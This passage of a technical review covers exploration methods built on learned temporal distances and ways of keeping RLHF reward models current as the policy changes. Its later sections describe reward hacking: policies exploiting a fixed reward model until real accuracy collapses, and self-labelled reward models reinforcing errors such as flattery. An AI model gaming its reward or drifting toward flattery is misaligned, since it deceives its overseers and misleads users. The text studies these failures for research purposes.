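Over an episode, the rewards add up to the total displacement along $z$. The limit on the right connects the embedding to temporal distance. If seven steps lead from one state to another, the two states' embeddings can be at most seven units apart, so the distance in the embedding never exceeds the fewest steps needed to get from one state to the other.

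Training repeats four steps:

1. The software draws a random direction $z$ for each episode, and the agent stores its transitions along with $z$.
2. The embedding trains to increase the reward on stored transitions, with a penalty for any step longer than one unit.
3. The software raises the weight of the penalty if steps are too long and lowers it if there is room to spare.
4. The policy trains on rewards computed from the updated embedding.

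The embedding is trained to maximize the reward, so it represents whatever takes the most steps to change. For a four-legged robot, a two-dimensional embedding represents the robot's position on the floor. Leg angles take only a few steps to change, so the embedding mostly leaves them out. This keeps the robot from spending its training on new poses. Park and colleagues report that their simulated four-legged and humanoid robots were the first to learn varied locomotion from images without a task reward.

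METRA's reward does not fade as the agent revisits states. Training increases the learned length of each visited step to one unit, after which the step earns up to 1 however often the agent repeats it. Visits can therefore raise a state's reward, which favours familiar routes over new ones, much as a classifier's pessimism about unseen states does.

### Nearby places that METRA leaves out

The one-unit limit should hold for every pair of adjacent states, but the algorithm can enforce it only on pairs the agent has visited. The embedding can therefore place an unvisited state anywhere.

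Suppose the agent knows a corridor of ten cells, which a one-dimensional embedding places at 0 to 9. One skill moves right ($z=+1$) and another moves left ($z=-1$). Cell 5 has a side door the agent has never used, and the network happens to place the state behind it at 4.2. Going through the door changes the embedding by −0.8, so the rightward skill gets a reward of −0.8, compared with 1 for stepping to cell 6. The leftward skill would get 0.8 for going through, but it gets 1 for stepping to cell 4. Both skills therefore get more reward by staying in the corridor, even if a hundred more cells lie behind the door.

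An accidental visit to the state behind the door does not always help. If the rightward skill goes through the door, training moves that state up towards 6, where entering it earns as much as walking on. If the leftward skill goes through, training moves the state down towards 4, and equal numbers of visits by both skills roughly cancel out. An estimate that is too high leads to visits that correct it. If the network had placed the state at 7, the rightward skill would have earned 2 for entering, and the one-unit limit would have applied to the resulting visits and pulled the state back to 6 or below.

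Better data could fix the door's embedding, but Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue in *COLLIE* that METRA leaves out some nearby, reachable areas even when the embedding is correct. COLLIE steers METRA with a few human labels, multiplying METRA's reward by a weight that is small near states labelled as bad. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot started in the middle of four circular areas labelled as bad, each with a radius of 12 units and a centre 20 units away. The robot could physically cross these areas. It learned to walk around them but left the ground just behind them unexplored. The same happened when the researchers set the weights by hand to give ideal guidance.

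They explain this with a sketch in which the embedding equals the robot's true position. A skill whose direction is due north has to go around the northern hole. Once the robot is past the side of the hole, it earns 1 for each further step north, 0.71 for a diagonal step back towards the area behind the hole, and nothing for a step straight sideways. Because the number of steps is fixed, its best path continues due north. Skills that point slightly east or west of north pass the hole on that side and then move further away from the area behind it, so no skill earns more by entering that area.

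Luan and colleagues increased the number of skill dimensions from two to four to test whether two were too few to represent such paths. Plots of the robot's paths showed the same gaps, which fits their explanation. But both this test and the original observation come from guided training. Under plain METRA, the robot walked straight through the holes, and about a quarter of the squares it visited lay inside them. These experiments therefore do not test the sketch's prediction of what METRA would do around real obstacles.

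Multiplying the reward by the weight also worked better than adding the two. In the test with holes, multiplication scored 1,149 (safe squares visited minus unsafe ones) and addition scored 354. Adding the weight also rewards a robot for standing still in a good area.

### Rewarding distance from what the agent has seen

Bae, Park and Lee (2024), in *TLDR*, observe that METRA tends to head for the farthest states it knows and to neglect less visited ones. Their method trains an embedding to spread random pairs of visited states apart, subject to the same one-unit limit on neighbours. It then rewards a state for being far from its $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample of past experience:

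$$r(s) = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s_j)\rVert\Big)$$

A state whose nearest neighbours are 8 units away on average gets a reward of 2.20. After many visits to the area, when the average has dropped to 1, the same state gets 0.69. This self-correcting loop should lead the agent to visit the regions behind the holes, where the embedding is correct and no visited state is near.

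It helps less with the side door, because a new state can earn a lower reward than a familiar one if the network places it among familiar states. If the sample contains each corridor cell once and $k$ is 2, the state at 4.2 is 0.2 from cell 4 and 0.8 from cell 5. Its reward is ln 1.5, or 0.41, compared with 0.69 for cell 5.

TLDR uses the distance in two further ways. It picks the most isolated state in a sample as a goal, and it rewards a second policy, which takes the goal as an input, for every reduction in the distance to that goal. The exploring policy then takes over from there. In tests on simulated robots that observed their own coordinates, TLDR covered more ground than METRA, RND and three other methods, with large gains in mazes, except on a simple running robot, where METRA covered more. When Bae and colleagues replaced the shortest distance in the goal-reaching reward with dynamical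 distance learning's average distance, coverage fell. With images as input, a four-legged robot learned more slowly with TLDR than with METRA.

Environments that change every episode need a different kind of memory, because a place visited yesterday may not exist today. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, reward each new state by its distance from the closest state earlier in the same episode. They use a distance under the current policy that also takes failures into account:

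$$d(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_\gamma(y \mid y)}{p_\gamma(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_\gamma(y \mid x)$ measures how much of its future the policy spends in $y$ after starting from $x$, with later steps counting for less. If the policy always reaches $y$ after $k$ steps, the distance is $k \ln(1/\gamma)$. If it gets there only with probability $p$, the distance grows by $\ln(1/p)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky two-step route from the earlier example has a distance of 2.51 and the safe three-step route 0.32, so the safe route is now shorter.

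The previous state is always in the episode's memory, so the reward for a new state cannot exceed the distance covered by the last step. This distance is large when the policy rarely takes that step. If the policy goes through a door in one episode out of 20 and never reaches the other side in the rest, the distance is about 3.1. Once the policy goes through every time, the distance falls to 0.1. The reward therefore shrinks as the agent learns the route, even though the memory starts empty in each episode.

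On the hardest task in MiniGrid, a set of small, randomly generated puzzle worlds, the method nearly reached the best possible score within 20 million steps, about half as many as the strongest competitor, NovelD, needed. NovelD partly relies on visit counts within the episode. It failed completely on another MiniGrid task when Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the observations, because every state then looked new. The distance-based agent still did well, probably in part because its training compares how often a state follows $x$ with how often it occurs overall. Independent noise lowers both frequencies by the same factor, so the comparison is unaffected.

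Two other methods from 2025 also use temporal representations but direct exploration differently. Regret-aware skill discovery trains more on skills the policy is still improving at than on those that have converged. C-TeC learns embeddings that match states with their own futures, and rewards the agent for visiting states whose futures the embeddings predict poorly.

### Old labels in a new embedding

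METRA stores each trajectory with the direction $z$ that produced it, but the embedding keeps changing. Suppose a trajectory went east when the embedding represented east as (1, 0). If the embedding later represents east as (0, 1), the trajectory gets a reward of 0 under its stored $z$, although the agent did what the skill required. Training on the old $z$ also pulls the embedding back towards its earlier state.

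Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, fix this by relabelling. Their method, GenDa, replaces the stored direction with the one in which the trajectory actually moves, according to a slowly updated copy of the embedding:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert}$$

In the example, the new label is (0, 1) and a step east earns its full reward again. With relabelling, however, the embedding could send every trajectory in the same direction and still match all the labels perfectly, so the loss includes another term that pushes the directions of different episodes apart.

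GenDa also hides absolute position from the policy, so a skill for walking forward works from any starting point. The table shows success rates on simulated humanoid tasks in which a second policy chooses among the learned skills.

| Task | METRA | GenDa after 2 million steps | GenDa after 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, random goal | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Random start, random goal | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
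| Easy maze | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Hard maze | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Park, Oh and colleagues report that GenDa matches the final performance of earlier methods with a fifth of the interaction. On a four-legged robot, the agent could not learn useful skills efficiently without the relabelling. Removing the restriction on position left coverage high but hurt performance from random starts. Training more often on each piece of data helped GenDa but made the earlier methods unstable, as one would expect if many of their labels were out of date.

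Relabelling helps the agent use the trajectories it has, but it gives no extra reward for trying the side door. The preference for long distances also remains, and according to the paper, it hinders the small, precise movements needed for tasks such as handling objects.

### A similarity that falls with each visit

All of these methods begin with arbitrary guesses about unvisited states. A similarity between states can work better if it starts high everywhere and falls where the agent has been. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) find this behaviour in single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, which has no novelty bonus. The agent tries to reach the same goal state in every episode and gets no reward, even when it succeeds.

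One part of the auxiliary model turns a state and action into a unit-length vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a possible future state into a unit-length vector $\psi(s_f)$. Contrastive training makes the product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)$ high when $s_f$ came later in the same episode and low when it comes from elsewhere in the data. The policy picks actions with a high $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$, where $g$ is the goal. If $\phi(s,a)$ equals the average vector of the states that follow, choosing actions this way amounts to maximising the discounted sum of an intrinsic reward $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$, the similarity between a state and the goal.

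At the start of training, all states have nearly the same vector, so they are all similar to the goal. Suppose two visited states have the vectors (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44), with the goal at (1, 0). Their similarity to the goal is 0.9 and their similarity to each other is 0.62. The vectors have a fixed length, and most of it comes from the first component, which is the same in both and so doesn't help distinguish them. Training therefore moves them towards (0, 1) and (0, −1), where their similarity to each other is −1 and their similarity to the goal is 0. An unvisited state whose similarity to the goal is still 0.9 now gives a higher reward than either. The loop is self-correcting because visiting a state lowers its reward.

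Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity between the vectors of visited states and the goal's vector falls to zero under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the vectors start as a shared part plus independent random noise, that the batches are large and the learning rate is small, that the goal is not among the visited states, and that the goal's vector stays fixed. In a real network, training on visited states can also move the goal's vector, especially when the agent is close to the goal.

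Once the agent finds the goal, the loop reverses. In the data, the goal now follows every state on the successful path, so training makes these states more similar to it. Each success makes the path more attractive, and in this case the designer wants the loop to reinforce itself.

One test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent moves a stack of disks between three locations and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. Every state had its own vector in a table, to rule out effects of neural networks. Once training was under way, the states the agent visited most were the least similar to the goal. After the agent had found the goal, they were the most similar, so the correlation between visits and similarity went from negative to positive.

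When they replaced the vectors with a lookup table that stored a separate similarity for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. This is probably because a table entry for a state and the goal changes only when the goal appears in the data, which never happens before the agent has found it. With vectors, training a state against other visited states also changes its similarity to the goal.

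The effect also depends on how the agent collects data. When the agent trained in a four-room maze with goals drawn evenly from the whole maze instead of a single goal, the similarity of frequently visited states no longer fell, and exploration failed.

The method still relies on unvisited states starting out similar to the goal. When the researchers gave the states in one room vectors pointing directly away from the goal, the agent avoided the room and found other routes. They present this as a way to keep an agent out of dangerous areas, but unlucky initial vectors could also keep it out of useful ones. A neural network also spreads what it learns to neighbouring states, so the agent doesn't have to visit every point in a continuous space, but this could make an unopened door look as unpromising as the corridor around it.

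### Distances that collapse without reward

Another family of learned distances depends on the task reward. A bisimulation metric treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. For a fixed policy in an environment without randomness, it satisfies

$$d(s_1,s_2) = |r(s_1)-r(s_2)| + \gamma\, d(s_1',s_2')$$

where $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the next states. (With randomness, the last term becomes a Wasserstein distance between the possible next states.) The aim is to ignore details that don't matter for the task, such as the colour of a wall.

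Until the agent finds a reward, the first term is always zero, and the only bounded solution is a distance of zero between all states. Training gradually shrinks the distances toward zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two states that start 1 unit apart are 0.9 apart after one full update and 0.005 apart after 50. An encoder trained to reproduce these distances maps every state to the same point. An elliptical bonus computed from that encoder would be the same for new and familiar states when the agent most needs help finding its first reward.

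Adding an intrinsic reward to $r$ keeps states apart only while their bonuses differ, so the collapse can resume once the bonuses fade everywhere. Temporal distance avoids this cause of collapse because every step adds to the distance, rewarded or not.

### Learning the representation, the skills and the task together

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, present an agent called Wayfarer. It trains three networks at once on the same replay buffer:

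1. A representation network learns features that change as slowly as possible along the agent's trajectories.
2. A skill network learns two skills for each feature, one that earns reward for raising its value and one for lowering it.
3. The main network learns from the task reward when to use a skill and when to choose a single action.

In an environment with two rooms joined by a door, the slowest feature might be close to −1 throughout one room and +1 throughout the other. A skill rewarded for raising this feature learns to go through the door. As with METRA, the rewards over an episode add up to the feature's total change. A constant feature would be even slower but useless, so the training requires the features to have a fixed size and to be uncorrelated. The software discards the one constant feature that remains.

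Some things, such as a countdown timer, change slowly and steadily whatever the agent does, so a skill could collect reward for those changes by waiting. The representation network therefore also learns to predict the agent's action from two observations some steps apart, which encourages it to represent what the agent can control. ICM uses the same idea to ignore moving leaves.

The skills change with the features, so a skill that once reached a useful place may later go elsewhere. To preserve useful behaviour, Wayfarer records the single actions taken while a skill runs and also trains the main network on them, so the network can later repeat the behaviour without the skill. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent mostly used skills shortly after it first entered a room and switched to single actions as the room became familiar.

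Wayfarer played ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, its median score was 0.69 and its mean 0.54. It beat Rainbow and IQN, two established agents that also learn without a model of the game, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which trains on experience simulated by a learned model. Lintunen and Machado also compared versions with and without the skills after 100 million frames. The skills multiplied the median score by 2.5 but the mean by only 1.2, so the benefit varied widely between games. A version that used the skills only for exploration, without learning when they are useful, did about as well as the full agent in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall.

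In the detective game Private Eye, one skill led the player to a gun needed to solve the case, and the agent learned it within the first 6% of training. Reaching the gun takes about 600 correct actions in a row. Some skills also worked in places the agent had never seen. After 0.4% of training on Montezuma's Revenge, when the agent knew only the first room, a skill that moved right and down ladders did the same in the next room. The researchers picked these examples, which show that such transfer can happen but not how often.

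In Pitfall, the agent learned one skill for crossing a deadly puddle and another for jumping over holes and climbing out after a fall. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in that game.

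## Retraining a reward model while the policy changes

Most of the auxiliary models so far train only on the agent's own behaviour. A reward model also needs external labels, either people's preferences or marks of correct and incorrect. It is a network that learns from these labels to predict how good a behaviour is. The agent then trains on the predictions, which takes much less human effort than asking a person to judge each behaviour.

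To collect preferences, the designer shows a person two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(R(a)-R(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks that response and 1.31 if they pick the other, and the gradient on the scores is almost three times as large in the second case. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

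Under a count bonus, each visit to a state automatically lowers its reward. With a retrained reward model, a visit changes the reward only once someone labels it, and the label can move the reward either way. The labels therefore determine whether the loop is self-correcting or self-reinforcing for a given behaviour, but the policy determines which behaviours the labeller sees. If the model overrates a behaviour, the policy produces more of it, and new labels can correct the mistake as long as labelling continues. An underrated behaviour gets no new labels because the policy avoids it, so the mistake remains, just as an overestimate of the noise in a cell kept Bhaskara and Wang's agent away from it.

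### Early evidence

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on comparisons between short clips of behaviour in Atari games and robot simulations. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agents improved. When they instead collected them all at the start, the agents did badly because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies never ended.

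In PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for simulated robots, the policy learns from a replay buffer that stores a reward with every step. These rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. If the model gave a stumbling step 0.9 early on and would now give it 0.2, a policy trained on the stored 0.9 would keep learning to stumble. PEBBLE therefore recomputes every stored reward after each update of the reward model. Before collecting any comparisons, it trains the policy on a novelty bonus, so that the first clips people compare show varied behaviour.

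The usual recipe for language models still trains the reward model only once, on pairs of responses from the starting model. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from those responses. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people would see stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### Why more of the old data does not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more labels before training starts can fail to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, however many labels there are. The cause is covariate shift, in which the inputs a model receives change while the correct label for each input stays the same. The resulting error persists when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces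 the true reward everywhere. Training then finds the parameters that best fit the old policy's responses, but different parameters would better fit the new policy's responses.

For example, suppose a policy picks a number $x$ between 0 and 2. The true reward rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at $x=2$. The reward model is a straight line, and its labels are the exact rewards. The first policy picks numbers between 0 and 1, where the line $R = x$ fits perfectly. Training the policy on that line moves it to $x=2$, where the true reward is 0. More samples between 0 and 1 would give the same line.

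If the designer refits the line using only new samples between 1.8 and 2, it becomes $R = 2-x$. This line also fits its data perfectly, but it moves the policy to 0, where the true reward is again 0. Refitting there gives the first line again, and the cycle continues because each refit corrects the latest mistake but loses the previous correction.

Pooling old and new data prevents the forgetting, but a straight line still cannot have a peak. While new samples make up less than about 15% of the pool, the line slopes upward and the policy stays at 2. Above that share, the line slopes downward and the policy goes to 0. A model that can bend once fits the pooled data much better, rising until exactly $x=1$ and falling after it.

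| Reward model | Samples used for the fit | Policy moves to | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1.8 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line | Both, under 15% new | 2 | 0 |
| Straight line | Both, over 15% new | 0 | 0 |
| Line with one bend | Both | 1 | 1 |

Shorter steps also help. Suppose the policy picks numbers within 0.1 of a centre, the designer refits the straight line to the latest picks after every step, and the centre can move by only 0.2 at a time. Starting at 0.5, the centre moves to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.1, where the refitted line slopes downward, so the centre moves back to 0.9. From then on it alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, and the true reward is 0.9 at both. Although the line is wrong about most of the range, it is accurate over the part the policy can reach next.

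### Reweighting the old labels

Fresh labels for each new policy would be expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They multiply each labelled pair's loss by an importance weight, which is how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair than the policy that originally wrote it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

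If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to write response $a$ and half as likely to write $b$, the pair counts double in retraining, since $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 2$. With enough data, the reward model then converges to the best fit it can achieve on the new policy's responses, with no new labels.

The method needs old samples where the new policy goes. It could not have corrected the straight line, because samples between 0 and 1 carry no information about 2. A language model gives every possible text some probability, which formally satisfies the condition, but a finite dataset may contain nothing like the new policy's responses. The proven bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If that weight is ten times as large, it takes 100 times as much data to keep the term of the bound that depends directly on sample size the same.

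In principle the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, which would take too much computation. The practical version works in rounds:

1. The software trains the reward model on the labelled pairs, using weights for the current policy. (In the first round, all the weights are 1.)
2. The policy trains on 100,000 samples. A penalty keeps it close to the policy that started the round, where the usual recipe keeps it close to the original model for the whole of training.
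3. The software resets the network that estimates long-run value, along with the optimiser's running averages, and starts the next round.

A large published reward model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results in place of human labellers. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which this reward model scored the trained model's response above a reference response. The baseline is PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for every model except the largest, where it is GRPO.

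| Model and task | Reward model trained once | Three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row averages several runs (three, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7). The baseline for Pythia 2.8B looks unusually weak, since DPO, a simpler method that trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, reached 64.8 with the same model. The extra rounds increased training time for Pythia 1B from 549 to 653 minutes.

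The importance weights probably did not cause most of this gain. Raw weights vary enormously for long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. With their settings, no weight can exceed about 1.002, and a pair that is $10^{43}$ times less likely under the new policy still gets a weight of about 0.91. The reward model therefore trains on almost the same loss as it would without the weights. Strengthening the weights by using powers up to 0.03 had no consistent effect on win rates, which ranged from 70.0 to 74.4, all above PPO's 64.4.

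Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty in step 2. In a separate set of single runs, PPO scored 59.6 and two corrected rounds scored 68.6. Changing only the penalty's reference point, with the original reward model, gave 67.5. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, but not as much. Changing the reference point resembles the short steps in the example, except that the reward model stayed the same. So the policy could evidently move further from the labelled data than the ordinary penalty allows before the reward model's scores became useless.

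The weights did matter in a small test problem where the policy picked a point on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the best point in three rounds. When the reward model was trained only once, the true reward rose and then fell.

In the language experiments, retraining the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples worked less well than retraining it every 100,000, although more frequent retraining should work better according to the theory. This is probably because the value network is reset every round and is inaccurate at first.

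### New labels from a rule checker

In mathematics, outside labels are easy to get because software can compare a response with a known answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule-based checker to update the reward model at every training step. The checker is more reliable when it accepts a response than when it rejects one. On a set of labelled responses, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, but it also rejected 204 correct responses, mostly because it couldn't find the answer in an unusual format. *Cooper* therefore relies on the checker only when it accepts a response.

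Each step of Cooper has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question. The reward model scores them, with the reference answer as part of its input, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The software picks one response that the checker accepts. A second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, trying again until the checker rejects the result. The reward model then trains to score the original above the rewrite, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

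The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper lists an average of 38.9 for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores beside it average 29.2. With the fixed model, the reward during training jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while accuracy on test problems collapsed from about step 120. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising, so updating the reward model prevented the collapse. However, Cooper scored only about half a point higher than the rule checker alone, and Hong and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

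They also checked whether constant updating damages the reward model. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled responses, stayed around 89.7% throughout training and varied by less than half a point, so it did not forget how to grade ordinary responses. However, this provides little evidence about whether the model can resist the current policy. The fixed reward model, whose parameters never changed, scored 89.4% on the same benchmark and would have scored the same after the policy learned to fool it. Measuring accuracy on fresh responses from the current policy would be more informative.

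The training pairs have a similar gap. The wrong responses come from the second language model, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong responses. If the checker accepts none of the 16 responses to a question, there is no pair, and the reward model learns nothing from it.

### Labels without an outside judge

Because open-ended tasks have no answer key, *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the policy writes better responses after training than before, and labels the new policy's response to each prompt as preferred over the old policy's. The reward model retrains on these pairs and on pairs it ranked earlier, and the policy then trains again on the updated scores.

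A filter removes some of the wrong labels. It discards a pair if the current reward model scores the new response lower than the old one by at least one standard deviation of the old responses' scores. For example, if that standard deviation is 2 and the old response scores 4, the filter discards the pair when the new response scores 1. If the new response scores 3, the method keeps the pair and labels the new response as better, despite its slightly lower score.

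The main experiment split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, for a policy update, a reward-model update and a second policy update. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with those of a reference model, and corrects the score for length. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, won 23.1% of these comparisons. Three policy updates with a fixed reward model raised this to 47.2%, while Mutual-Taught reached 54.1% with two. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the reward model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.8% after one update and 87.0% after two. Nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

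Old and new data worked best together, as in the example with the bent line. When the reward model was retrained only on pairs it had ranked earlier, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. When it was retrained only on comparisons between the new and old policies, the policy's score dropped less, but the reward model's accuracy fell slightly.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, remove even the comparison between policies. Their method, SAVE, labels the current policy's responses using the reward model's own scores. An added output, the value head, estimates the average score for each prompt. SAVE labels a response good if it scores above this estimate and bad if it scores below, and drops those too close to call. If the estimate is 1.0, a response that scores 1.6 is good and one that scores 0.2 is bad. SAVE then trains the reward model to score the good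 responses higher and the bad ones lower. It repeats this process at every step, just before the policy update, and relaxes the rule for dropping close calls as training goes on.

The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3% when the responses came from Qwen3-4B, and to 76.7% when they came from a weaker model. Further training on existing human-style preference data gave 76.4%. Qwen3-4B's responses gave 76.5% when the policy was frozen, so more than half of the small 1.3-point gain depended on the policy changing during training.

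R2M, also from 2026, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which the policy produces its text, so the reward model's input changes along with the policy. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared R2M with their own method, SAVE. Qwen3-4B scored 51.7 on AlpacaEval 2 without either method, 52.0 with R2M and 53.3 with SAVE. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored 30.2, 32.6 and 33.5 respectively.

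The next table compares the designs. Each row uses a different test or policy, except the last two, so scores are comparable only within the same row.

| Method | What keeps the reward model current | When | Fixed reward model | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Old labels, reweighted | Every 100,000 samples | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Cooper | Rule checker and rewritten wrong answers | Every step | 29.2 | 58.0 |
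| Mutual-Taught | New policy's response counts as better | Once, between two policy updates | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| SAVE | Its own score against the prompt's average | Every step | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| R2M | The policy's hidden states as extra input | During policy training | 51.7 | 52.0 |

### When the model and the policy share a mistake

When a reward model labels its own training data, retraining can preserve its errors. In the straight-line example, the policy has moved to 2, where the line gives its highest score. If the line also labels the new samples, they all get high scores, refitting changes nothing, and the policy stays at 2, where the true reward is 0. A skill classifier's reward for familiar states reinforces itself in the same way.

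Labelling by age has a similar problem. Suppose the first reward model slightly overrates flattery. Training makes the policy's new responses more flattering than its old ones, the method labels the new ones as better, and the retrained reward model overrates flattery even more. The filter doesn't help, because it removes only new responses with much lower scores, and flattering responses score higher.

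Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training the policy on the reward model's score leads it toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly. They argue that this makes the policy a good source of training data. That would be true if an outside judge labelled the responses, but SAVE labels them using the reward model's own scores. If a response should score −1 but scores 4 on a prompt with an average of 1, SAVE labels it as good and raises its score further, when training should correct the error.

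There is little direct evidence that a policy and its reward model have settled on the same shortcut, but several experiments show self-made labels doing harm. When SAVE used the actual average score of each group of responses instead of the value head's estimate, the reward model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to about 69%. The drop from this small change in labeling was more than five times the full method's gain. Part of the reason may be that a group average always splits a group into good and bad, even when all its responses are equally good. Something else must also contribute, because a variant that paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest also forced a distinction, and its accuracy stayed at about 76%.

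Ackermann and colleagues tested RLP-SPG, an older method that labels new responses by whether they agree with most of the policy's other responses. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1, compared with 62.9 for a reward model trained once, and its results varied widely between runs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from URPO, which trains one model as both policy and judge. With URPO, purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and the method still needed human preference data.

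The good results for Mutual-Taught and SAVE are evidence against the worry, since outside judges and fixed benchmarks confirmed them. But the runs were short, with only two policy updates in Mutual-Taught's main experiment. A second round over the same prompts brought further gains, but each model in that round restarted from its original weights, which limits how far an error can build up. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the updates continue indefinitely.

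Outside labels don't completely solve the problem either. The survey reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time. It also describes APO, which treats training as a game in which the reward model learns to give lower scores to whatever the policy currently produces, so that errors that inflate the policy's scores don't last.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced adversarial imitation, which uses the same kind of game to copy an expert. A classifier trains to tell the expert's recorded states and actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for those that the classifier attributes to the expert. The recordings supply the outside information, and everything the policy does is automatically labeled "not expert". With a perfect classifier, one common form of the reward is the logarithm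 of the ratio between how often the expert visits a state and how often the policy does. If the expert spends 10% of its time in a state and the policy 2%, the reward there is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. It falls to 0 when the policy also spends 10% of its time there, and to −0.69 at 20%. The loop corrects itself, as it does with a count bonus, but it pushes the policy's visit frequencies toward the expert's instead of making them equal across states.

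### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar outputs

A designer who can't get new labels can instead keep the policy's output close to what the reward model knows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by turning a curiosity bonus around. A predictor network learns to reproduce an internal layer of the reward model on typical responses, and its squared error is then subtracted from the score:

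$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\hat r$ the reward model's score, $T$ the frozen internal layer, $P$ the predictor and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

In the straight-line example, suppose the penalty is twice the squared distance beyond 1, the edge of the data. The adjusted score $x - 2(x-1)^2$ is highest at 1.25, where the true reward is 0.75 instead of 0. But the policy would still have stopped at 1.25 if the true reward had kept rising all the way to 2, because the penalty depends on distance from the data, whether or not the reward model is wrong there.

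Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ gives more chances to find a good response, but also to find one that fools the reward model. The researchers trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and on the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. Each table cell gives the percentage correct at the best $N$, then at $N=512$.

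| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
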